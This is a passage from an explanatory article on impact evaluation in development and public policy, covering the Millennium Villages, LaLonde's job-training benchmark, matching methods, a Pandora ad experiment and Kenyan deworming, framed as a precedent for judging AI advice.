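# Impact evaluation in development aid and public policy as a precedent for judging AI advice

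## The problem of knowing what advice changed

Impact evaluation is the study of how much a programme or piece of advice caused the outcomes that followed. Governments and aid agencies use it to decide whether a job-training course or a school-meals scheme is worth its cost, and economists have argued for decades about how to do it well. The same problem of establishing cause arises when AI systems advise people on careers, health and business, where the consequences may take years to appear.

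Suppose a thirty-year-old bookkeeper asks an AI system whether she should leave her job and train as an electrician. It recommends that she train. She does, and five years later she earns $15,000 a year more than she did. Some or all of that increase might have happened without the advice, because wages rose generally, she got older and more experienced, and her old firm might have made her office manager. If that promotion was coming, the advice may have cost her money even though she earns more than before. Similarly, someone who retrains and ends up earning less may still have gained if their old trade collapsed in the meantime. To judge the advice, she would need to know what she would have earned without it, which no one can observe.

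### Potential outcomes and selection bias

Economists describe the problem with two numbers for each person, called potential outcomes. Y(1) is the bookkeeper's income five years on if she follows the advice, and Y(0) is her income at the same date if she does not. The effect of the advice on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes happens, and the other is the counterfactual. Clemens and Demombynes (2013), in *The New Transparency in Development Economics*, give the same definition for a job-training programme, except that their Y is the change in income rather than its level. They argue that any serious evaluation needs an explicit way of estimating the counterfactual.

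Evaluators cannot measure what advice changed for any one person, so they work with group averages. The simplest comparison is between people who followed the advice and people who did not. Suppose an employment office offers an AI careers adviser to 1,000 people (the figures are invented). Four hundred consult it and retrain as it suggests, while the other 600 never open it. Five years later, the followers earn $52,000 on average and the others $42,000, a gap of $10,000.

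Write D = 1 for the followers, D = 0 for everyone else, and E[…] for the average over a group. The gap is then:

E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]

Now subtract and add back one quantity, E[Y(0) | D = 1], which is what the followers would have earned had they left the advice alone. The total stays the same, but it splits in two:

{E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1]} + {E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]}

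The left-hand bracket is the effect of the advice on the people who followed it, which economists call the effect on the treated. The right-hand bracket is selection bias, the income gap that would have existed between the two groups even if nobody had taken the advice. The office's records show only the sum of the two. The followers may have been ambitious people with savings who would have done well anyway, or people who had just lost their jobs and had the least to lose by retraining.

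| | If followers were better placed | If followers were worse placed |
|---|---|---|
| Followers' income, with the advice (observed) | $52,000 | $52,000 |
| Followers' income, without it (never observed) | $49,000 | $39,000 |
| Other people's income (observed) | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| Effect on followers | $3,000 | $13,000 |
| Selection bias | $7,000 | −$3,000 |
| Observed gap | $10,000 | $10,000 |

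The observed rows are identical in both columns, but the effect in one is more than four times the effect in the other. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. If people who followed the advice differ in other ways from people who didn't, comparing a million of each produces the same bias with a smaller margin of error. Evaluators can adjust for recorded differences such as age or schooling, but records rarely include ambition.

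### What a lottery fixes

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the offer. Say 2,000 people apply for the careers adviser and the office draws lots for 1,000 places. Because the draw doesn't depend on ambition or savings, winners and losers should have the same Y(0) on average over many possible draws, so the selection-bias bracket is zero on average. Any single draw can put more of the ambitious people in one group by luck, but such imbalances shrink as the groups grow, and ordinary margins of error allow for them.

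The lottery determines only who gets the offer, though, and people still choose whether to use it. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 winners again consult the adviser and retrain, and that the left-hand column of the table is the true one. The winners, users and non-users together, average $46,000. The losers, who had no access, average $44,800. The difference of $1,200 is the effect of the offer, also called the intention-to-treat effect. The winners' average includes the 600 who never used the adviser because dropping them would leave a self-selected group of users and bring back the selection bias.

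If the offer did nothing for the 600 people who ignored it, the average gain of $1,200 came entirely from the 400 who took it up. Dividing $1,200 by the take-up rate of 0.4 gives an average gain of $3,000 among those 400. This is the effect of use, or the local average treatment effect. It applies to people who use the adviser because they were offered it, and does not measure what the other 600 would have gained from using it. If some people who were not offered the adviser use it anyway, the divisor becomes the difference in the rate of use between the two groups.

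The division is valid only if the offer works solely through use of the adviser. If the invitation letter by itself prompted the 600 non-users to ask for a raise, and they ended up $500 better off on average, the effect of the offer would rise to $1,500. The division would then give $3,750 per user, overstating the adviser's effect. In the example, every user acted on the advice. If some had read it and carried on as before, the division would give the effect of consulting the adviser, which may be much smaller than the effect of doing what it recommends.

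Attrition and low statistical power can undermine even a well-run lottery. Attrition, the loss of people from the study before the final measurement, restores selection bias if, for example, the people whose retraining went badly stop answering surveys. Low statistical power means a poor chance of detecting a real effect. Low take-up greatly reduces power. At 40 per cent take-up, the effect of the offer is only 0.4 times the effect of use, so a trial needs about six times as many people to detect it as it would if everyone took part.

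### The Millennium Villages

A well-known dispute in development economics began when a project skipped the comparison group. The economist Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University led the Millennium Villages Project, which started in Sauri, Kenya, in 2004 and by the end of 2006 covered 14 clusters of poor villages in ten African countries. Its staff delivered fertiliser, bednets against malaria, schools, clinics, roads, water and power lines all at once. This cost about $150 per villager per year, roughly the average local income. The project was meant to reach the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' 2015 targets on poverty, health and education, within five years.

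In June 2010 the project's staff published results for five sites. They compared each site with itself three years earlier and presented 18 of the changes as the project's impacts. The "biggest impacts" they listed for Sauri included a fourfold rise in the share of households with a mobile phone.

This kind of before-and-after comparison uses the villages' own past as the counterfactual. As Clemens and Demombynes point out, that is valid only if nothing would have changed without the project. But mobile phones were spreading across the whole of Kenya at the time.

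Michael Clemens, of the Center for Global Development in Washington, and Gabriel Demombynes, of the World Bank, had already tested the claims with public data in *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference?* (2010). They used the Demographic and Health Surveys, household surveys that many countries repeat about every five years, to work out how the same indicators had changed in the rural areas around three of the sites. They then subtracted each region's change from its village's change. Economists call this method differences-in-differences, and it assumes that without the project the villages would have followed the regional trend.

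| Indicator and site | Change over three years (percentage points) | Change after subtracting the region's |
|---|---|---|
| Households with a mobile phone, Sauri (Kenya) | +30 | 0 |
| Measles vaccination, Sauri | +31 | +12 |
| Small children sleeping under treated bednets, Sauri | +52 | +21 |
| Births with a skilled attendant, Sauri | −5 | −12 |
| Households with improved sanitation, Pampaida (Nigeria) | +28 | +2 |
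| Small children sleeping under treated bednets, Pampaida | +36 | +35 |

When the villages were compared with the areas around them, the apparent effect on phone ownership disappeared. The effect on bednets in Pampaida stayed almost the same, because hardly anyone else in that part of Nigeria was getting them. Averaged over all the indicators and the three sites, the estimated effect was about half the before-and-after change.

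The project's leaders objected that the comparison was unfair because other programmes were giving bednets and fertiliser to the surrounding regions too. But the comparison was meant to measure what the project added, so the right counterfactual was the villages without the project, and they would presumably still have had their share of the other help reaching rural Kenya.

Clemens and Demombynes were right not to treat their own figures as the true effects. The project had picked its sites by judgement, so the villages may already have been on a different path from their neighbours. Maize yields hint at such a difference. Sauri's farmers harvested 1.9 tonnes per hectare before the project arrived. Yields in the surrounding lowlands more than doubled in the three years to 2007, but still averaged only about 1.25 tonnes.

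The next dispute was over child mortality, the project's main outcome. In May 2012 *The effect of an integrated multisector model* (Pronyk, Muniz and colleagues, 2012), published in the *Lancet*, reported that deaths among children under five were falling by 7.8 per cent a year at the project's sites, three times the 2.6 per cent in rural areas of the same countries. Within days *The Millennium Villages Project Impacts on Child Mortality*, by Demombynes and Prydz, showed that both numbers were wrong. The "before" figure covered the five years leading up to the project and the "after" figure covered its first three years, so the midpoints of the two periods were four years apart. Pronyk and colleagues had divided by three. Dividing by four gave a decline of 5.9 per cent a year. The national figure came mostly from years before the project began, when mortality was falling more slowly, and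 newer surveys put the national decline at 6.4 per cent. On these numbers, child mortality was falling slightly faster in the countries as a whole than in the Millennium Villages.

The project withdrew the national comparison, and Sachs, who had earlier rejected differences-in-differences for his project, agreed that national trends over comparable periods were the right yardstick. In the corrected paper, Pronyk and colleagues still estimated that mortality had fallen by 32 per cent relative to matched comparison villages. But the researchers had added those villages only in the project's third year and had reconstructed their earlier mortality from mothers' birth histories, so the estimate was weaker evidence than one based on a comparison group in place from the start.

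*The Millennium Villages Project* (Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues, 2018) reports a more careful study, done after the project had run its full ten years. The researchers used data from 2006 and earlier to find areas that had resembled each of ten project sites at the outset. They chose comparison villages at random within those areas, usually five per country, and registered their methods before collecting any results. In each country, they surveyed 300 households in the project villages and 300 in the comparison villages. Of 40 outcomes, 30 were significantly better in the project villages. Under-five mortality was 62 per 1,000 births in the project villages and 85 in the comparison villages, and twice as many farming households in the project villages used mineral fertiliser. Poverty measured by consumption was the same in both groups, at 60 per cent, and mobile phone ownership was nearly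 the same, at 72 per cent in the project villages and 69 per cent in the comparison villages. The project met ten of its 31 targets.

This is much better evidence than the 2010 report, and it makes it hard to argue that the project achieved nothing. But nobody had collected baseline data in the comparison villages, so Mitchell and colleagues could not subtract any advantage the project villages may have started with. They also lacked household data for three sites, in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania, and had to match those on geography alone. These three sites had the largest estimated gains, and they acknowledge that poor matching could explain some of those gains.

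*Aiming High and Falling Low* (Masset, García-Hombrados and Acharya, 2020), an outside evaluation of a later site in northern Ghana, was less favorable. It found mostly small impacts, with no effect on monetary poverty, undernutrition or child mortality. The team had the advantage of choosing comparison villages at the start, in 2012. *Reconciling Evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project* (Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) replies that one site running for under five years yields noisy estimates, and that a non-significant result doesn't prove there was no effect. Both points are fair, though the reply comes from people with a stake in the matter, including Sachs.

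Deciding how long to wait before measuring is also difficult. Clemens and Demombynes describe the Southwest Project in China, a similar five-year package for poor villages in the 1990s, which had a proper comparison group. When the project ended, incomes had clearly risen more in its villages than in the others, but five years later the average village outside the project had gained just as much.

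Gelman and colleagues give two reasons why the project did not choose its villages by lottery. The first is that the package consisted of measures already shown to work, often in trials, so the open question was whether anyone could deliver them together on budget, which a control group would not help answer. The second is that there was no money to work with control sites or to offer them the package later. The first reason is weakened by the fact that the project's staff made claims about more than delivery. Clemens and Demombynes proposed a cheap remedy for the next 20 or so sites, which was to pair similar candidates and choose one of each pair at random. A lottery for the original 14 sites would have had limited statistical power, but it would have removed the argument over how the project chose its villages.

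### The randomised-trial movement

Before the project reached Sauri, Mexico's government had shown that a large anti-poverty programme could include random assignment. In 1997 it launched Progresa, which paid cash to poor rural mothers on condition that their children attended school and the family went for health checks. The programme could not reach every village at once, so for the evaluation its designers randomly chose which of 506 villages would start first. Of these, 320 began in 1998, and the other 186 served as the control group until they joined around the end of 1999.

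Progresa attracted a lot of attention from economists, as did the trials that Michael Kremer at Harvard and Esther Duflo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were running with their colleagues. In 2003 Duflo, Abhijit Banerjee and Sendhil Mullainathan founded the Poverty Action Lab at MIT, now the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab or J-PAL, to fund randomised trials, help researchers run them and bring the results to governments. Around the same time Dean Karlan founded Innovations for Poverty Action, a non-profit that runs trials with J-PAL. Some of the early work used existing lotteries. India reserves a third of village council headships for women and picks the councils at random, so Duflo could show that councils led by women invested more in drinking water and roads.

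Over the next fifteen years the method went from a speciality to a standard tool. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank adopted impact evaluation. J-PAL worked with the American Economic Association on a public registry where researchers can record their planned analysis before the data come in, which makes it harder to search for a favourable outcome afterwards. The National Bureau of Economic Research's working papers are the main outlet for new economics research in the United States, and the share using randomised trials rose from under 5 per cent in 1980 to almost 15 per cent in 2018. Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics "for their experimental approach to alleviating global poverty". Critics, some equally eminent, still dispute how far results from one place apply in another.

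In 2026 the method is well established, but its funding is insecure. The Trump administration closed the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) in 2025 and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department on 1 July. USAID had supported J-PAL through a fund called Development Innovation Ventures, and Karlan was the agency's chief economist until February 2025. USAID was also the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys, whose data two outsiders had used to check the claims about Sauri. The closure halted those surveys, and they have only partly resumed, with interim private funding.

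## Job training in the United States: whether records can replace a control group

Randomised trials cost money and take years, while records of who joined a programme and what they later earned often already exist. If statisticians could correctly estimate a programme's effect from those records, governments would need far fewer trials. In the 1980s the economist Robert LaLonde tested this on a training programme that had run a randomised trial. He set aside the trial's control group and tried to reproduce the result without it.

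### The National Supported Work trial

The programme was the National Supported Work demonstration, which the Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation (MDRC) ran at ten sites in the United States in the mid-1970s. It enrolled people with very poor job prospects: women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, ex-offenders and high-school dropouts. The women on welfare had to be out of work, have no child under six, and have drawn benefits for 30 of the previous 36 months.

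MDRC used chance to decide which qualified applicants got in. The winners had a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months, mostly in services for the women and construction for the men. They worked in crews of three to five and met often with a counsellor. Pay started below the going rate and rose with good attendance and performance, and when the time ran out they had to find ordinary work. The losers got nothing from the programme. The trial covered 6,616 people and cost about $9,100 for each woman on welfare and $6,800 for each of the other trainees, after subtracting the value of what they produced. (These figures and LaLonde's earnings figures are in 1982 dollars.)

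In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) compared the two groups' earnings after the programme. The trained women earned $4,670 in 1979 and the control women $3,819, a difference of $851. The trained men earned $5,976 in 1978 and the control men $5,090, a difference of $886. In 1975, before the programme, trainees and controls of each sex had earned within $40 of each other, as expected when a lottery decides who is trained.

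This is a good but imprecise benchmark, especially for men. MDRC scheduled late interviews for only a random part of the sample, and many of those people never completed them. LaLonde had usable earnings data for 297 trained men and 425 controls. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the men's estimated effect of $886 runs from roughly −$50 to $1,800, and MDRC had found little effect for men. A statistical method has therefore clearly failed if its estimate is off by several thousand dollars, but not if it is off by a few hundred.

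### LaLonde's test

LaLonde kept the trained group and replaced the control group with men from two national surveys. He drew about 2,500 from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), which follows American households from year to year, and about 16,000 from the Current Population Survey (CPS), linked to Social Security earnings records. These men were very different from the trainees. In 1975 the PSID men earned $19,056 on average and the CPS men $13,650, while the men about to enter training earned $3,066. LaLonde therefore also built smaller comparison groups, for instance by keeping only men who were out of work when surveyed.

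He then applied the corrections that economists of the time would have used. The simplest was a regression that adjusts for age, schooling and race. Differences-in-differences, the method later used on the Millennium Villages, compares growth in earnings. A fuller regression adjusts for everything on record, including earnings before training. The most ambitious method, developed by the economist James Heckman, tries to correct for unrecorded differences. It models who joins the programme, uses that model to estimate how far the unrecorded traits of joiners shift their earnings, and subtracts that shift. This requires assumptions about how those traits are distributed, or about which facts affect joining but not earnings.

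The table shows the estimated effect on yearly earnings with the large comparison groups. LaLonde ran several versions of Heckman's method, and the table uses the version that leaves the most variables out of the earnings equation.

| Method | Women, PSID | Women, CPS | Men, PSID | Men, CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | $851 | $851 | $886 | $886 |
| No adjustment | −$3,357 | −$3,363 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
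| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | −$2,143 | −$2,650 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Differences-in-differences | $3,097 | $3,578 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Adjusted for everything on record | $2,097 | $1,041 | −$1,228 | −$805 |
| Heckman's two-step method | $1,129 | $1,102 | −$1,333 | −$22 |

When LaLonde ran the same methods with the trial's control group, the estimated gains in earnings ranged from $833 to $861 for women and from $662 to $899 for men. The choice of method made a large difference only when the comparison group was wrong. An official who relied on the fullest regression with the wrong group would have concluded that the programme lowered men's earnings by around $1,000 a year.

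Some estimates in the table come close to the trial's result, but an economist without the trial wouldn't know which ones. The $425 for men, for example, is well within the margin of error. But the trainees were younger than the PSID men, so their earnings would have grown faster anyway, and once LaLonde allowed for age the estimate fell to −$749. The trainees' earnings had also slumped just before they enrolled, from about $2,900 two years before training to about $1,500 the year before. Economists call this slump Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who documented it in 1978. People often sign up for training after a run of bad luck and would have partly recovered without it, but a differences-in-differences estimate includes that recovery in the programme's effect. A careful economist would therefore have had good reasons to reject the $425, but would have ended up with a worse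 estimate.

The standard safeguard was to check for an "effect" on earnings before the training started, when there could not have been one. This check rules out many of the bad estimates, but one of LaLonde's comparison groups passed it and still gave the wrong answer. The group consisted of 118 PSID women who had received welfare in 1975 and were not working in the spring of 1976. Their 1975 earnings were within about $100 of the trainees', yet every method he tried with them gave an effect of around $3,000, roughly three and a half times the trial's figure. The margin of error was about $1,000 either way, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the gap, and nothing in the records would have revealed the problem.

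LaLonde concluded that non-randomised evaluations of training programmes might contain "large and unknown biases". By then, the federal government had already tentatively decided to randomise at some sites of its training programme. LaLonde also noted that he had only one calendar year of earnings data from before the programme, so he could not test methods that need a longer history.

### Propensity-score matching

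Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba suspected that the problem lay more in the comparison groups than in the idea of using records. To estimate what a high-school dropout earning $3,000 would later have earned without the training, a regression on LaLonde's data relies on a sample made up mostly of married men earning several times as much. In *Causal Effects in Non-Experimental Studies* (1998), Dehejia and Wahba proposed comparing the trainees only with survey members who resembled them.

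The obvious way is to pair people who are alike in every recorded respect, but the supply of pairs soon runs out. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 types of person, and twenty make more than a million. The propensity score gets round this by boiling the characteristics down to one number, the probability that someone with those characteristics is in the trained group:

p(X) = Pr(T = 1 | X)

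Here X stands for everything on record about a person before the programme, and T = 1 means the person was a trainee. In 1983 the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved that if comparing people with the same X removes selection bias, then comparing people with the same score p(X) removes it too. A trainee and a non-trainee with the same score may differ in age and schooling, but over many such pairs the differences average out.

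In practice, the analyst pools the trainees with the survey members, fits a model that predicts who is a trainee, and uses it to give everyone a score between 0 and 1. Each trainee then gets one or more matches from the survey, the people whose scores are closest to his. The analyst discards everyone else, which in this case means most of the survey. If trainee i earned Yᵢ and his matches earned Mᵢ on average, the estimated effect over N trainees is:

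(1/N) × Σ (Yᵢ − Mᵢ)

Matching each trainee to several survey members gives a steadier estimate, but the extra matches are less similar to him. As Dehejia and Wahba explain in *Propensity Score-Matching Methods for Nonexperimental Causal Studies*, it makes sense to match one survey member to several trainees when suitable people are scarce, because otherwise trainees matched later get poor matches. If nobody in the survey has a score near a trainee's, the method cannot estimate the effect for him.

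Because of Ashenfelter's dip, Dehejia and Wahba wanted two years of earnings from before the programme, so they dropped the men whose 1974 earnings they could not obtain. This left 185 trainees and 260 controls, for whom the trial's estimate was $1,794, about twice LaLonde's. Matching the trainees to survey respondents gave estimates close to this, and for a while better statistics seemed to have solved LaLonde's problem.

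### Whether the recovery held up

In papers published in 2001 and 2005, the economists Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd returned to the wider sample of men and found that matching's success depended on which men were included. The 185 were only 62 per cent of LaLonde's trainees, and they were worse off, with 60 per cent unemployed in 1975 against 37 per cent of his full group. Dropping men based on facts from before the programme doesn't undo the randomisation, so $1,794 is a fair benchmark for those who remained. But without a trial, an analyst could not have known that matching worked for this group and not for the larger one.

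Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the exercise with ten methods, several of which use machine learning. They separated two conditions that earlier work had tended to treat as one. Overlap means that every kind of trainee has counterparts in the comparison group. Analysts can check this in the data, and can restore it by dropping people who have no counterpart. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who got the training is unrelated to what they would have earned without it. No test of the data can prove that this condition holds, and it fails if trainees are more determined than survey members with the same age, schooling and past earnings.

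Once Imbens and Xu had trimmed the samples to fix the overlap, the choice of method hardly mattered. When they compared Dehejia and Wahba's men with the CPS, all the estimates were close to the trial's estimate of $1,911. When they compared the same men with the PSID, all the estimates were negative, while the trial's was $306, though in samples this small the gap could be chance. Most of the modern estimates for LaLonde's original men were negative too. Agreement among ten sophisticated methods is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because they all lack the same facts.

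Imbens and Xu also repeated LaLonde's check on earnings from before the programme, now usually called a placebo test. They treated 1975 earnings as the outcome and adjusted for the other characteristics. With the randomised controls, the estimated "effect" was close to zero. With the survey groups, every method produced a large negative estimate, even in the CPS comparison that had done so well on the real outcome. This removes the reason for trusting the main CPS estimate, and Imbens and Xu think the good match with the CPS may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence". It doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, because the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings and the placebo test can't.

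Estimating who benefits was harder than estimating the average effect. In the trial, estimated effects for men with different characteristics ran from −$236 to $3,817. Estimates from the untrimmed CPS sample ran from −$5,667 to $7,102 and suggested that the program had harmed over a quarter of the trainees, even though the same method got the average about right. Trimming the sample narrowed the range, but it was still wider than the trial's.

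Imbens and Xu give one example where adjustment looks credible, a study of how the size of a lottery prize affected the later earnings of players in Massachusetts. The researchers had six years of earnings from before the win, and the data pass the placebo tests easily. The case is favourable because chance largely determined the prizes. Still, the long earnings history helped by capturing much of how the players differed and by supplying several outcomes for the tests.

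### The same test on 35 million listeners

Digital platforms record behaviour in far more detail than a 1970s survey did, and for millions of people. An experiment at Pandora, an American internet radio service, makes it possible to check whether such records can replace a control group. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. For 21 months from June 2014, Pandora randomly gave almost 35 million listeners different amounts of advertising. The lightest group heard 2.7 ads an hour on average and the heaviest 5.0. Each extra ad per hour cut listening in the final month by about 2 per cent and led a few more people to pay for the version without ads. The effect on listening took more than a year to reach full size, so an experiment of a month or two could have found only a third of it.

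Like LaLonde, Goli and colleagues then tried to reproduce the experimental result from the records. They used the 18 million listeners in the control group, whose exposure to ads varied only for ordinary commercial reasons. The table gives the estimated effect of one more ad per hour. All the subscription figures adjust for whether the listener was a subscriber at the start.

| Method | Hours listened | Days active | Chance of holding a paid subscription |
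|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% | +0.145 points |
| Records, simple regression | −3.5% | −1.1% | −0.097 points |
| Records, adjusted for age, postcode and past behaviour | −6.3% | −4.2% | −0.145 points |
| Records, using differences in advertiser demand | −11.5% | −8.9% | not estimated |

Adding controls made the estimates for listening and subscriptions worse, though most analysts would expect it to help. The last row comes from an attempt to imitate a lottery by using the fact that advertisers pay more attention to some age groups in some cities. The hope was that this would shift the number of ads without being related to listening habits, but the method produced the largest errors in the table. Comparing the same listeners 20 months apart gave a better estimate for days active but overstated the effect on hours nearly threefold. Because the data covered 18 million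 people, most of these wrong estimates would have looked very precise.

The error on hours probably arises because advertisers cap how often one person may hear the same ad in a day. People who listen for many hours use up the ads meant for them and then hear fewer per hour, so heavy listening goes with light advertising in the records partly because listening reduces advertising. The error on subscriptions is more worrying because the estimate has the wrong sign. The experiment disproved the idea that ads put people off before they grow attached enough to pay, but Goli and colleagues point out that this idea would be a sensible explanation for the mistaken estimate.

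Pandora was measuring a small effect, which a modest bias can easily outweigh. A larger effect might still have been detectable. The problem isn't limited to Pandora, though. The Advertising Research Foundation (ARF) summarises a study of 15 ad experiments at Facebook, where estimates from records were off by a factor of three for half of the experiments. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) brought together 26 specialists from online platforms and universities. *Evaluating for the Long Term*, their paper, reports broad agreement that this kind of bias is to be expected. Active users tend to stay active partly because of things missing from the platform's records, such as how much free time they have.

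An AI company that has chat logs and later outcomes for its users, but no randomised comparison, is in the position of LaLonde's economist without the trial. If users who took its advice to retrain earn more three years later, some of them may have asked after a bad year and would have recovered anyway. The logs may include details that labour surveys lacked, such as a user's savings or reasons for asking, but only when the user mentions them. Messages written after the advice can't be used for adjustment, because the advice may have changed what the user wrote. The most useful extra data would be each user's earnings for several years before the first question, which would allow better matching and placebo tests. The company would also need the same data on people who asked similar questions and got different advice, along with a record of why the advice differed, such as a change of model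 on a known date. The best check would be to vary the advice at random for a small share of users on one kind of question, then compare the result with an estimate made from the logs alone. If the two differ, the company has little reason to trust the logs on other questions. Agreement would be encouraging but might not carry over to those questions, just as Dehejia and Wahba's encouraging result for 185 men did not hold up in other samples.

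## Deworming in Kenya: twenty years of follow-up and a dispute over the data

LaLonde's benchmark used people's earnings a few years after a training programme. A school health trial in western Kenya has followed its participants for much longer. The first pupils took deworming tablets in 1998, and researchers were still asking about their incomes in 2019. Little in the early results suggested what later surveys would find. Very little other evidence exists on how deworming affects adult income, so anyone considering paying for it has to judge how far to trust one study.

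### The trial

Intestinal worms infect about one person in five worldwide and can stunt and weaken children. The drugs cost less than a dollar per child per year, much less than testing for infection, so the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends treating all schoolchildren in badly affected areas. In 1998 a charity, Internationaal Christelijk Steunfonds, began doing this at 75 primary schools with over 32,000 pupils in Busia, a farming district. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) reports that over 90 per cent of the children had worms, and more than a third had moderate or heavy infections.

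The charity could not start everywhere at once, and the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer used the delay to create a comparison group, as Mexico's government had done with Progresa. They split the schools into three groups of 25. Group 1 started in 1998, Group 2 in 1999 and Group 3 in 2001. They listed the schools by area and number of pupils and assigned them in turn to Groups 1, 2 and 3, rather than drawing lots. Aiken, Davey and colleagues (2015), in *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme*, call this "quasi-randomization". The lack of a lottery is probably a minor flaw, because the groups looked broadly alike at the start and a school's place on the list seems unlikely to affect its pupils' adult earnings.

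About 75 per cent of pupils in the treatment schools took the drugs, compared with under 5 per cent in the control schools. The treatment schools also taught pupils to avoid worms by washing their hands, wearing shoes and staying out of fresh water.

In 2004, Miguel and Kremer published results for the first two years. The share of pupils with moderate or heavy infections was 25 percentage points lower in treatment schools than in schools still waiting for treatment. Fieldworkers made unannounced visits to check attendance and found it about 5 percentage points higher. But exam scores did not improve in either year, and neither did weight for age.

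Worms spread through eggs in faeces, so treating some children also protects others. Miguel and Kremer found fewer infections among untreated pupils in the treatment schools, and reported the same for schools nearby. This is a good reason to assign treatment by school, because a trial that treated half of each class would compare treated children with partly protected ones and understate the benefit. *Exploiting Externalities to Estimate the Long-Term Effects of Early Childhood Deworming* (Ozier 2018) looked at local children who were babies when the programme arrived and received no tablets from it. Ten years later, their cognitive test scores were higher by the equivalent of 0.5 to 0.8 years of schooling, though they were no taller.

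### Ten, fifteen and twenty years later

In 2003 the researchers drew a random sample of about 7,500 pupils and began following them around Kenya and abroad. They surveyed about 84 per cent of those still alive at roughly 10 years (2007–09) and 20 years (2017–19), and a similar share at roughly 15 years. Survey rates were about equal in the treatment and control groups, so attrition is less likely to explain the results. The control group, Group 3, started treatment in 2001, so these comparisons show the effect of about 2.4 extra years of deworming rather than deworming compared with none.

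*Worms at Work* (Baird, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) found that, after ten years, people with wage jobs earned about 20 per cent more if they came from treatment schools. Women from those schools were also about a quarter more likely to have attended secondary school. The wage result is weaker evidence because it leaves out the many people in the sample who were still studying and others who farmed. If deworming changed who took a wage job, comparing only wage earners brings back selection bias, despite the original assignment of schools to treatment.

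The later surveys covered farming and household consumption, and by then nearly everyone had left school. Hamory and colleagues combined the survey rounds to get the estimates below, which are in 2017 dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. "Older" pupils are those who were over 12 when the programme began.

| Yearly outcome | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Change from control group |
|---|---|---|---|
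| Household consumption per person, everyone | +$305 | −$10 to $620 | +14% |
| Older pupils | +$886 | $450 to $1,320 | +46% |
| Younger pupils | −$179 | −$540 to $180 | −8% |
| Own earnings, everyone | +$80 | −$70 to $230 | +7% |
| Older pupils | +$258 | $50 to $470 | +22% |
| Younger pupils | −$75 | −$270 to $120 | −6% |

For the whole sample, the data are consistent with anything from no gain in consumption to a gain of nearly 30 per cent. The 20-year survey alone gives a smaller estimate of $199, with an interval that also includes zero. All the measured gain is among the older pupils. Men's consumption also rose more than women's ($513 against $89), but that difference could be due to chance.

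Most participants were parents by the 20-year survey. Hamory and colleagues proposed studying the participants' children next, but the 2021 paper has no results on them.

### How tablets could have raised earnings

An evaluator writing in 2000 would have concluded that the programme got rid of worms and brought children to school but did not help them learn. If the evaluator had used exam scores as a surrogate for adult earnings, they would have predicted no economic benefit. A formal model for predicting late outcomes from early ones would have had the same problem if it relied on those scores.

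The mismatch can also be a reason to doubt the later result. If deworming raised incomes by a tenth or more, it should first have changed something about the children. In 2018 a researcher at GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, examined the likely ways deworming could have raised incomes in a memo, *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*. At the time, the 10- and 15-year surveys together suggested an income gain of around 14 per cent.

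Weight gain explains almost none of the increase in income. Pooled trials suggested that mass deworming adds about 0.1 kg, and studies of twins imply that this would raise adult income by about 0.1 per cent. Cognition is harder to rule out. The most relevant trial, in Guatemala, found almost no effect on intelligence, but its margin of error allowed for a gain of up to 4.7 IQ points, which might raise income by 5 per cent. The Kenyan pupils had completed 0.15 more grades of school by the ten-year survey, with a margin of error that included zero. If a grade adds between 5 and 15 per cent to income, the extra schooling would raise it by roughly 1 or 2 per cent.

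Schooling does fit the age pattern. Hamory and colleagues found that older pupils gained 0.45 years of school and younger ones almost nothing. But women gained more schooling than men and had smaller economic gains. The researchers suggest that housework, childcare and a shortage of jobs open to women limited those gains, which is plausible but means that schooling can't be the full explanation.

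They also found that people from treatment schools were 4 percentage points more likely to live in a city, up from 45 per cent, and worked about two more hours a week outside farming. This helps explain where the extra money came from, but not why deworming would lead people to move to cities. Friendships may be one reason, since older pupils from treatment schools were 6 percentage points more likely to have heard about a job from a primary-school classmate (13 per cent of the control group had).

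Another explanation is that the first doses matter most. Many older pupils in the control schools left before the tablets arrived, while younger ones stayed and received several years of treatment. The gap between the treatment and control groups would then be larger among older pupils. Hamory and colleagues call this explanation tentative because little is known about how the benefits vary with the number of doses.

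### The 2015 re-analyses

In 2015 epidemiologists at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published two re-analyses of the original trial. Miguel and Kremer had given them the data, the code and a list of known errors. Aiken and colleagues first reran the 2004 analysis using its original methods. Most of the discrepancies were trivial, such as rounding. More importantly, the 2004 paper had wrongly marked a fall in anaemia as statistically significant.

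The serious mistake was in the code for spillovers between schools, which counted pupils at only the 12 nearest schools instead of at every school within 6 km. The table shows what changed, with 95 per cent margins of error, when Aiken and colleagues corrected all the errors.

| Effect on attendance, percentage points | 2004 paper | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment schools compared with control schools | +5.1 (±4.3) | +5.7 (±2.7) |
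| Spillover from other schools within 6 km | +2.0 (±2.5) | −1.7 (±5.9) |
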